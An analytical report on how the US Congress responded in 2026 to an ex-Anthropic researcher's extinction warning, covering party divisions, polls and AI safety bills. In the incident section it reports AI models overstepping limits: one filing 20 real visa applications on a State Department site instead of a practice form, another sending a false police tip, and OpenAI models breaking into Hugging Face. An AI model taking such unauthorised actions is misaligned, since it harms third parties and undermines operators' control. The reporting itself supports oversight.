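On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his equity. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) reports that he mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons", and said that AI making itself more intelligent scared him most.

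Several colleagues still at Anthropic backed him in public. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, who wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen in the next few years.

These endorsements made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee who had misrepresented his colleagues. They are good evidence that some of the people who build AI fear extinction, much as Toner had told the Senate two years before, but weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because employees of one company may share assumptions as well as information.

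Members of Congress began responding within a day. On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. By Friday, according to Solender, dozens of members wanted urgent action, most of them Democrats and a handful Republicans. They had no common plan. Ted Lieu promoted his bill for a "kill switch", Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who co-sponsored Lieu's bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

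Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had already suggested one privately to Democratic leaders. Some members of existing committees resisted the idea, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance of happening. Hakeem Jeffries had not decided.

eNCA reports that on Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed less about what Congress should do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let companies police themselves.

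On Sunday Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", and Speaker Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the US lose the race with China. Congress returned from recess on Monday. According to eNCA, Chuck Schumer wanted every senator to receive a classified briefing on AI-enabled cyberattacks, the testing of frontier models and China's access to advanced chips. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

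By Solender's count, the House then had only four working days left before the election. Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers and nothing broader. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that, as of Tuesday, September 15, Senate majority leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but was not sure that it would "get any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch that day, several of them said.

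That lunch may be the best single measure of how urgent the majority considered the subject. Senators had no audience to impress there, and one week after Coxon's post they spent most of the time on other matters.

### The doubters

The most senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong. In the member's experience, people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. Advocates who favor a softer approach have long feared this reaction, and this member is likely to become a chair in January 2027. The member still supported a select committee, reasoning that it would be a waste for their own staff to learn so much about AI when another panel could do it. Support for a new committee therefore doesn't reliably show how worried a member is.

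Several House Republicans distrusted the companies' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) collects their comments. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist and technology founder, saw a "false sense of urgency". He argued that any executive predicting doom could stop the work in his own company, so something else had to be going on. Brad Knott of North Carolina was wary of big businesses that use big government to suppress competition.

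Downing's point is a fair challenge to Altman or Amodei. They usually answer that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals. That is a reason to want rules for everyone, though it is also convenient for an executive to believe. Knott's suspicion is plausible too, because large companies can afford compliance costs that small ones cannot, but it fits some of the record badly. Senators Warren and Blumenthal, citing press reports, said that executives at three of the largest AI companies had objected earlier in 2026 to mandatory government testing, even though it might have protected them from smaller competitors.

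Neither objection applies well to Coxon, who had left and given up his shares. By the standard Hawley set out in 2024, he was a more credible witness than the executives. He may still be wrong about the future, even if he is honest and has no money at stake, and the anonymous Democrat's objection was about the prediction.

Other Republicans doubted Congress's ability to respond more than the warnings themselves. Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed a kill switch but did not think lawmakers had the expertise to direct an emerging technology. When asked about acting before the end of the year, Ralph Norman of South Carolina said the subject was too complex.

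Trump went furthest, calling the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He was already hostile to regulation before Coxon spoke. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in early August he accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". He and Johnson both argued that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Toner had called this argument an "all-purpose excuse" in 2024, when she told Hawley that China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling to keep up. But she was answering people who wanted no regulation at all. Johnson was arguing against a moratorium, and a pause by the United States alone would plainly help its competitors.

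Some Republicans tried to keep their distance from the president without opposing him. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to lead on regulation. Jay Obernolte suggested that Trump was attacking excessive regulation rather than all oversight. Obernolte wanted Congress to act soon, before "a Chernobyl moment".

### Incident reports and the October letter

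Coxon testified to the New York City Council on October 5, when he and other former insiders warned about losing control of AI. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward while the city considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also appeared but could not say how large the risk was. A city council has little power over frontier models, but Menin was able to schedule a hearing, which the Democrats in Congress could not do.

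The companies kept disclosing incidents. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reported on September 17 that OpenAI had found six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behavior. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had been assigned to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The executive branch reacted quickly, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance.

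The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Incidents in which an attacker tricked the model fall into a different category. That distinction would have helped lawmakers classify the Hugging Face break-in.

House Democrats wanted such reports to reach Congress as well. In late October Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce, Science and Judiciary committees, wrote to five leading AI companies. Pallone's news release, which Targeted News Service carried on October 29, announced a request for reports of safety incidents within 48 hours. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, dates the letter to October 27 and gives its terms:

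- by November 11, each company should list the cases it had already identified in which a model escaped control or someone got around its safeguards;
- after that, it should report each new case within 48 hours of discovering it;
- if the case involved critical infrastructure, it should report within 24 hours.

The companies had no legal duty to answer, and it is unclear whether any of them met the deadline. They also had a reason to be brief because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew about it is as useful to someone suing the company as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

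The 48-hour limit is also less strict than it looks, because it starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic's model sent its false tip in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The rule would have shortened only the second delay. Casar and his colleagues had already complained in their August letter to Johnson that Anthropic failed for months to detect its models' attacks on other organizations. Requiring companies to monitor their models closely would do more to speed up detection than a reporting deadline.

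Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin are in line to chair their committees in January 2027. If they do, they will be able to follow up an unanswered letter with a subpoena.

### What Coxon's warning changed

Coxon probably increased Congress's attention to extinction risk, because members began calling for action within a day or two of his post, many in direct response to what he and his colleagues had written. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post had more than 100 million views within days. A view on X may be only a glance, but probably few congressional staffers missed the post.

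A comparison with August supports this. That month more than 1,100 employees of technology companies, including Amodei, signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to manage the pace of AI development. Sanders cited the letter when he called on three companies to pause, but its careful request got far less attention than the man who resigned in September and said bluntly that people might die. This fits the email trials in which policymakers responded better to people describing their own experience, although the letter may also have got less attention because its message was less alarming and Congress was away.

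Coxon was only one of several influences on Congress. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and members reacted long before he spoke. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on the shutdown bill on July 23. In August, two letters to OpenAI and Anthropic carried 51 signatures from House Democrats, according to Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), though some members may have signed both. Days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Obernolte attributed his own urgency to recent "warning shots", which seems to refer to the incidents more than the resignation.

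The election gave members another reason to speak. Voters were uneasy about AI, and Democrats could blame Republicans for inaction without political risk. Joe Morelle of New York said that AI should be a top priority for the next Congress and that Republicans "should be ashamed". Such statements may be sincere, but a party would also make them seven weeks before an election regardless of who had resigned. Electoral motives explain Luna's call for a special session less well, because she was contradicting her own party's Speaker.

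These causes are too close together to separate. Coxon's warning was more believable because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it led members to look at the break-in again. Without his warning, the August letters and the approaching election would probably have kept AI on the agenda, but with fewer members talking about extinction.

His effect on what members proposed seems smaller. Lieu's and Obernolte's bills both dated from July, and Sanders and Casar had announced their ban on September 3, five days before the resignation. Members mostly turned to proposals they had already written. In Congress, a sudden alarm often helps whoever has a bill ready. This suggests that the slower work of advocates and think tanks, which can look useless for years, may matter most just after such an alarm.

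Interest in AI lasted through November, but less of it concerned extinction. Hendrix and Jackson's list of planned investigations, which they maintained until November 24, has a category for AI companies alongside others for data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk's businesses. Its newest entry was about the chip maker Nvidia. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of business malfeasance at the company and abuse of power at the Commerce Department. Those subjects have little to do with AI escaping human control. Chris Van Hollen did make independent evaluation of AI companies part of his campaign to lead the Senate Democrats, but he lost on December 1. The same day, the House Science Committee, still under Republican control, held its hearing on how AI is improving American lives.

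## Counting lawmakers' positions: how far the parties differ

The members of Congress who reacted to Coxon's resignation chose to speak, and reporters chose whom to quote, so these reactions alone can't show how far the parties differ. Two people have tried to measure the difference by looking at other members too. A journalist sorted members by hand and found a wide gap between the parties. An independent researcher had language models score members' public statements and found no clear gap on whether they take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously. The two asked different questions, so their results need not conflict.

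### Sorting members by hand

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, published a survey of Congress's views on AI. She used public statements and bills to classify each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. Members who had sponsored a bill for more safeguards or made skeptical remarks usually counted as critical. Members who had argued for deregulation usually counted as positive. One of her examples is Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, who wrote an article calling for easier permits for AI infrastructure.

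She found enough material to place 256 members.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Generally positive | nearly 70% | under 15% |
| Generally critical | under 15% | nearly 60% |
| Mixed (the remainder) | over 15% | over 25% |

Her party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, so one member is unaccounted for. A bigger problem is that 279 members, just over half of Congress, are not in the database. The percentages work out to about 80 positive Republicans and about 80 critical Democrats, in each case only about 30% of the party's members in Congress. The rest were mixed, took the opposite side or had left too little evidence to judge. Members who have said nothing about AI probably hold weaker views than those who have spoken, so the gap across all of Congress may be smaller than the one in the table, at least until every member has to vote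 on the issue.

Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her label. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious press staff for Democrats she had labeled critical called, emailed and texted her to say their bosses had more nuanced views. One of these Democrats, Dave Min of California, had warned of "a revolution" at the April roundtable. After her email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. She moved a dozen Democrats, including Min, from critical to mixed. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive. The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted to go from mixed to very positive.

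Without those dozen changes, about 92 of the 134 Democrats, or 69%, would have counted as critical, almost exactly the share of Republicans who counted as positive. The Republicans' apparently greater unity therefore comes from how offices answered an email. Democratic offices had a reason to resist being labeled critical, since AI super PACs were spending heavily in that year's elections. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the money "obviously affects members of Congress". But some of the complaints were probably fair, because a member can fear what AI will do to workers and still like what it does for medicine.

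The labels also combine two questions, whether AI is good and whether the government should restrict it. Bernie Sanders, who wants a moratorium on data centers, has said that AI is not inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it. A Republican who thinks AI is dangerous but Chinese AI would be worse could easily count as positive. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about regulating business long before ChatGPT, so a similar count for banking or oil would probably show a gap too.

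### Scoring statements with language models

The independent researcher used a different method, which cost a few hundred dollars. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's public statements about AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI threatened humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, a member who never mentioned the country scored 0, one who gave it as one reason among several scored 50, and one who gave no other reason scored 100. The researcher compared these scores with how liberal or conservative each member is, as rated by GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

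Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, which left 384. Only about 20 of them took AGI seriously, and ideology did not predict which ones. The extinction scores looked mostly like noise, though most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. Both parties talked a lot about China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China.

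The researcher checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but considered the scores noisy. They also depend on what a web search turns up, so a senator with a busy press office may look more engaged than a quiet representative who has read more. And a finding about 20 people is fragile. The researcher named 21 members who took AGI seriously and described what each worried about:

| | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
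|---|---|---|
| Take AGI seriously | 11 | 10 |
| of these, express some worry about safety | 10 | 4 |
| of these, worry mostly or only about losing to China | 1 | 6 |

If three of the Republicans had scored a little lower and three more Democrats a little higher, Democrats would have outnumbered Republicans two to one instead of equaling them. The count of Republicans worried about safety is also generous. It includes Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who talked about "bad guys" using AI to start pandemics, which is a concern about misuse rather than loss of control. It also includes Dan Crenshaw of Texas, mainly because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction risk.

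### What each count measured

The model scores mainly show how powerful members expect AI to become, while Mathur's labels mainly show what they want the government to do about it. Members who agree about how powerful AI will become can disagree completely about what the government should do. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off if nobody had discovered AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the country was now in a race. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also expects AI to become very powerful, but he drew the opposite lesson, saying Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity.

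The two counts are consistent where they overlap. Of the model scores, worry about safety is the closest to criticism of AI, and the parties differ widely on it. Among lawmakers who took AGI seriously, ten of the 11 Democrats and independents worried about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans.

This creates a problem for the advocates who brief congressional offices. A Republican who is persuaded that AGI is coming soon may conclude that the United States must build it first. Six of the ten Republicans on the list seem to have concluded roughly that. An advocate who explains how powerful AI could become, but has no good answer about China, could strengthen the case for developing it faster.

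Both counts also go out of date quickly. The researcher classed Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as concerned mostly with losing a race to China. By December 2026 she was calling for a pause in AI development, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Either her views changed or the models missed part of them. Before the midterms, Newsweek published its own scorecard of lawmakers' positions on AI, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

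### What Republicans emphasize

China is the Republicans' most common theme. Andy Barr of Kentucky told NOTUS that AI is "an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue." Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has compared winning in AI to keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if the country fell behind China, every other risk would "seem tame by comparison." On that view, even a large risk from AI is no reason to slow down, so warning her about the risk will not be enough to persuade her to slow down AI.

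Many Republicans also want light regulation for its own sake. Tom McClintock of California expects AI to bring "a quantum leap in the quality of life" and thinks the less the government is involved, the better. Vince Fong, also of California, said new rules now would stifle innovation. But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, and the previous summer Republican senators had joined Democrats in rejecting a House Republican plan to block most state AI rules for ten years.

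Energy is a newer theme. Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma said that many Republicans were asking how to build the power plants, transmission lines, pipelines and data centers that AI needs. He complained that some Democrats were busy convincing themselves that AI raises utility bills and that climate change matters more than winning the race. Armstrong sees the shortage of electricity as the problem, but many people who live near data centers object to the data centers themselves. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills.

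A smaller group of Republicans distrusts the technology companies on populist grounds, as a threat to ordinary people. The best known, Josh Hawley of Missouri, objects to the industry's ambitions as well as its products, and has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Anna Paulina Luna of Florida defied her own Speaker in September by calling for a special session on AI. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving Congress, shares the distrust but does not look to Congress for a remedy. He argued that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, so he doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

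Other Republicans worry about safety for reasons that have little to do with populism. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wants the country to stay ahead of China, but also wants investment in ways to oversee AI systems that do AI research. He is launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides of California. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group with no power over bills, but it gives advocates a list of members to visit.

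### What Democrats emphasize

Democrats talk more about guardrails, a word that covers anything from a warning label to a ban. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in July that he was "still freaked out by AI" and could not name a single law with AI guardrails that House Republican leaders had passed that term, according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). He overlooked the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 in 2025 and which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. But he was right that House Republican leaders had not passed rules for the developers of powerful models.

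Many Democrats describe AI as a problem of wealth and power. Greg Landsman of Ohio told NOTUS that the government was failing to protect people from "extreme concentration of wealth at the top", from the cost of data centers and from chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Chellie Pingree of Maine said lawmakers could not answer laid-off constituents by calling themselves pro-business. These concerns fit Democratic politics well. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out that AI can look like an attack on organized labor, that data centers may worsen climate change, and that technology executives attended Trump's inauguration.

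Chris Murphy of Connecticut fears that democracy could collapse under the "economic and the spiritual impacts" of advanced AI. He was one of the ten Democrats and independents on the list who voiced concern about safety, but grouping him with people who mainly fear a machine escaping control would be misleading.

Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, approaches AI from a national security perspective. She compares it to nuclear technology, which the country learned to use within limits. She proposes a committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. A Republican who cares about defense could accept much of this reasoning, though probably not her call for a pause.

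A few Democrats worried about extinction well before September 2026. Bill Foster of Illinois worked with neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, and he says he has become much more worried over the past five years. He compares AI to living organisms, many of which evolved to deceive others because deception helped them survive. Beyer enrolled in a master's program in machine learning in his seventies, and Lieu has a degree in computer science. The researcher who ran the model scoring concluded from this pattern that members who understand the technology fear it.

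Three people are too few to support that conclusion, and Republicans with similar training don't fit it well. Jay Obernolte is not on the list of 21, and Troy Downing dismissed the executives' September warnings. Technical training may help members take AI seriously without determining which risk they take most seriously.

### Why the split grew

AI used to be a rare subject on which the parties cooperated. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, recalls Nancy Pelosi telling him in 2023 that AI was the most important issue Congress would face. When the House task force reported in December 2024, all 24 members endorsed its recommendations. Magaziner told NOTUS that by mid-2026 much of that bipartisanship had "ground to a halt".

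Jacobson and colleagues studied how this can happen, using state legislatures from 2019 to 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states and examined four episodes in which states passed rules on AI. From these and earlier research they describe four "partisan triggers", meaning features of a debate that can lead politicians to divide by party:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tools a bill would use;
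- who takes part in the debate;
- which existing policy area the debate becomes attached to.

Only 129 legislators, about 2% of those invited, took part in the survey, and only about 43 of them were Democrats, so a modest difference between the parties could easily be chance. The case studies cover only bills that became law, which leaves out bills that failed because of partisanship. The study is still useful for understanding Congress because it shows that the same issue can unite the parties in one debate and divide them in another.

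The strongest evidence on how lawmakers define the problem comes from Idaho. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator, proposed rules for the software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. His bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias to correct, and the bill barely got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the bias requirement and argued that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The revised bill passed unanimously. In Colorado two years later, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Similar shares of both parties were worried about AI in general, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans in the survey calling its social and ethical risks a major concern.

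Congress follows this pattern fairly well. Members of both parties have supported action on abusive images and, in the May 2026 letter about Mythos, on software flaws. They divide more when the problem is climate change or concentrated wealth, on which the parties already had positions. By this reasoning, extinction should unite the parties, because neither had a position on it before AI. The even split on AGI fits that prediction, but the Democratic majority among the most worried members does not. China fits the pattern less well, because both parties fear losing to it, but many Republicans now use that fear to argue against safety rules.

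The parties differ even more over which policy tools to use. In the state survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted looser oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. In Illinois, for example, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. But a group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race to the state, even though it had no penalties.

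Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early agreement was "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept the same rule because it might prevent a stronger one. The House task force's advice to proceed in small steps may have been an example. The July dispute over the Obernolte–Trahan draft was also about tools. Lieu praised the two sponsors for working on a national framework but objected to the draft's three-year override of state laws on model development. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Both parties can support "a national standard" while disagreeing about whether states may go beyond it.

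Who took part in a debate also mattered in the states. When the researchers asked legislators whom they should listen to on AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Colorado's insurance debate, which produced the party-line vote, set industry groups against civil rights and consumer groups and included no academics. A year later, six academics supported the state's bill on facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. Republicans can also have a business reason to regulate AI when it disrupts an industry. In Idaho, companies that sell bail insurance helped write the bill because the software threatened their business.

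In Congress this trigger works less predictably. AI companies have far more lobbyists than they had in 2021, and their executives' closeness to Trump gives Democrats a reason to distrust them. But Republicans are no longer so willing to defer to the industry. Several House Republicans suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger for their own benefit, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman 2026) reports that distrust of Big Tech is also common among the public in both parties. The companies have also issued some of the loudest warnings about AI, which the state cases gave no reason to expect. A Republican who distrusts AI executives can treat that distrust as a reason to support regulation, as Hawley does, or to dismiss the warnings, as Downing does.

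Debates about AI take on some of the politics of the policy area they concern. The table shows how many state legislators thought the risks of each use of AI outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

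The gaps between the parties on weapons and policing are too large to be due to chance, but the gap on automating work could be. Legislators and campaigners can therefore improve a bill's prospects by choosing the setting it covers, a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep the debate from becoming another argument about crime.

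Members who want a select or joint committee on AI are, in effect, trying something similar. A new committee would let them discuss loss of control without first having to present it as a matter of trade, labor or defense. But its majority would still choose the hearings, and the study suggests that AI becomes more partisan as it develops into a policy area of its own. The parties might cooperate on such a committee, or they might just keep disagreeing there.

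The four triggers are broad enough that almost any party-line vote will fit at least one. They are also hard to separate. Colorado's two bills had different subjects and witnesses, and one mainly regulated private companies while the other regulated public bodies. Any of these differences could explain why some Republicans supported the facial recognition bill.

The framework also doesn't treat the president as a separate factor, although members of both parties told NOTUS how much he mattered. Magaziner said that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Fong called the president the strongest voice for American leadership in AI. When a party has no settled position on a new issue, a president can supply one very quickly. The timing fits this explanation, since the bipartisan task force reported a month before Trump returned to office. But lobbying, data centers and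 more capable AI systems also became more prominent in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show that Trump caused the split.

### How members compare with voters

Voters also differ by party, but less than members of Congress do. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults. 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters. Navigator Research and YouGov report their own surveys in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), respectively.

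| View | Poll in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October (蕃新聞) | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
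| The country should limit data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, October (蕃新聞) | 69% | 43% | 26 |

In both polls on regulation, 61% of Republicans wanted more of it. Yet in Mathur's count, fewer than 15% of Republican members were critical of AI. The parties differed by 12 to 26 points among the public and by at least 45 points among the members she classified.

Part of this difference comes from the questions. A voter who wants "more regulation" may mean something as mild as a label on AI-made videos, which many Republican members would probably support. Mathur also finished before the alarms of July and September. But public support seems to hold up when the question is more specific. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed,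 so it is very unlikely that most Republicans were.

Voters' priorities are closer to what their representatives say. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with other countries, and Democrats were more likely to stress the environment. Barr and Armstrong therefore express concerns that their voters share, but say much less about human control than those voters would.

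Many members of the public also worry about extinction. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though more people worried about humans misusing AI (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). A Politico poll found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were split on whether the country should slow down and risk falling behind, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of other countries. The 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously are similarly divided on whether to slow down, even when they agree that AI is dangerous.

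Members can differ from their voters on AI because few people vote on it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Mills reports that after the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "the bottom option", with 1% saying it drove their vote. A preference that decides so few votes puts little pressure on a member whose party leaders or donors want something else. The local ballot measures on data centers were different because people voted on that issue alone.

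Neither party has a secure advantage on the issue. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 42% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 29% said the Republicans would. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found a significant Democratic lead that month, but *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll had the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. Some of the variation probably comes from the answer choices pollsters offered. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

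## Bills and votes on AI safety

Both counts of members' positions relied largely on public statements, which commit members to very little. A bill ties its sponsors to exact wording that an opponent can quote in an advertisement, and a recorded vote makes members choose yes or no on a question they might have preferred to avoid. Bills and votes are therefore better evidence of what members would accept, though both can mislead.

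### What sponsorship and votes can show

Members of Congress sponsor many bills that they don't expect to pass. A senator in the minority can propose a new federal department without working out who would run it, because the bill won't become law. The sponsor may still lose some donors, but fewer than if the bill were about to pass. Lead sponsors also like to recruit a partner from the other party, because a bipartisan bill looks more serious. A list of lead sponsors can therefore look balanced even when hardly anyone else in one of the parties agrees with the bills.

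Bills that would restrict AI companies rarely advance. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from February, had 17 bills under "Restrictions on Developers", and none had moved beyond introduction. The bills that had passed one chamber would require much less of developers. Two would help small businesses learn to use AI, one would test AI as a tool for spotting dangerous consumer products, and one would have the Department of Homeland Security assess how terrorists might use AI. The Senate had also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who make or spread sexual deepfakes of them.

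Recorded votes also give a limited picture of how the parties differ, because leaders mostly schedule votes they expect to win. The bills that reach the floor tend to be ones that most members already support. Proposals that would divide the parties, or divide one party, tend not to get a vote, so there is no record of who would have supported them.

### The main proposals

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Six proposals received most of the attention in the debate about catastrophic risks. None of the six had become law by early December, and any bill still unfinished when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

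| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Harm addressed | Mechanism and penalty | State AI laws | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control, extinction | Compulsory federal testing; fines of at least $1 million a day | No override reported | In committee since September 2025 |
| Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Loss of control | A shutdown mechanism that a human can trigger | No override reported | Unveiled July 2026 |
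| Obernolte–Trahan bill (FRONTIER Act) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Broad federal rules for developers | Three-year override in the draft, for laws on model development | Draft in June 2026, bill in July |
| Senate Commerce talks | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | A legal duty to prevent catastrophe; power to block a model | Override | No text by mid-September 2026 |
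| Disclosure bill | Coons (D), Britt (R), Schatz (D), Lankford (R) | Secrecy about AI companies' work | Disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission enforces | No override reported | Announced September 24, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Extinction, loss of control | Permanent ban and temporary pause; up to 20 years in prison | No override reported | Unveiled September 23, 2026 |

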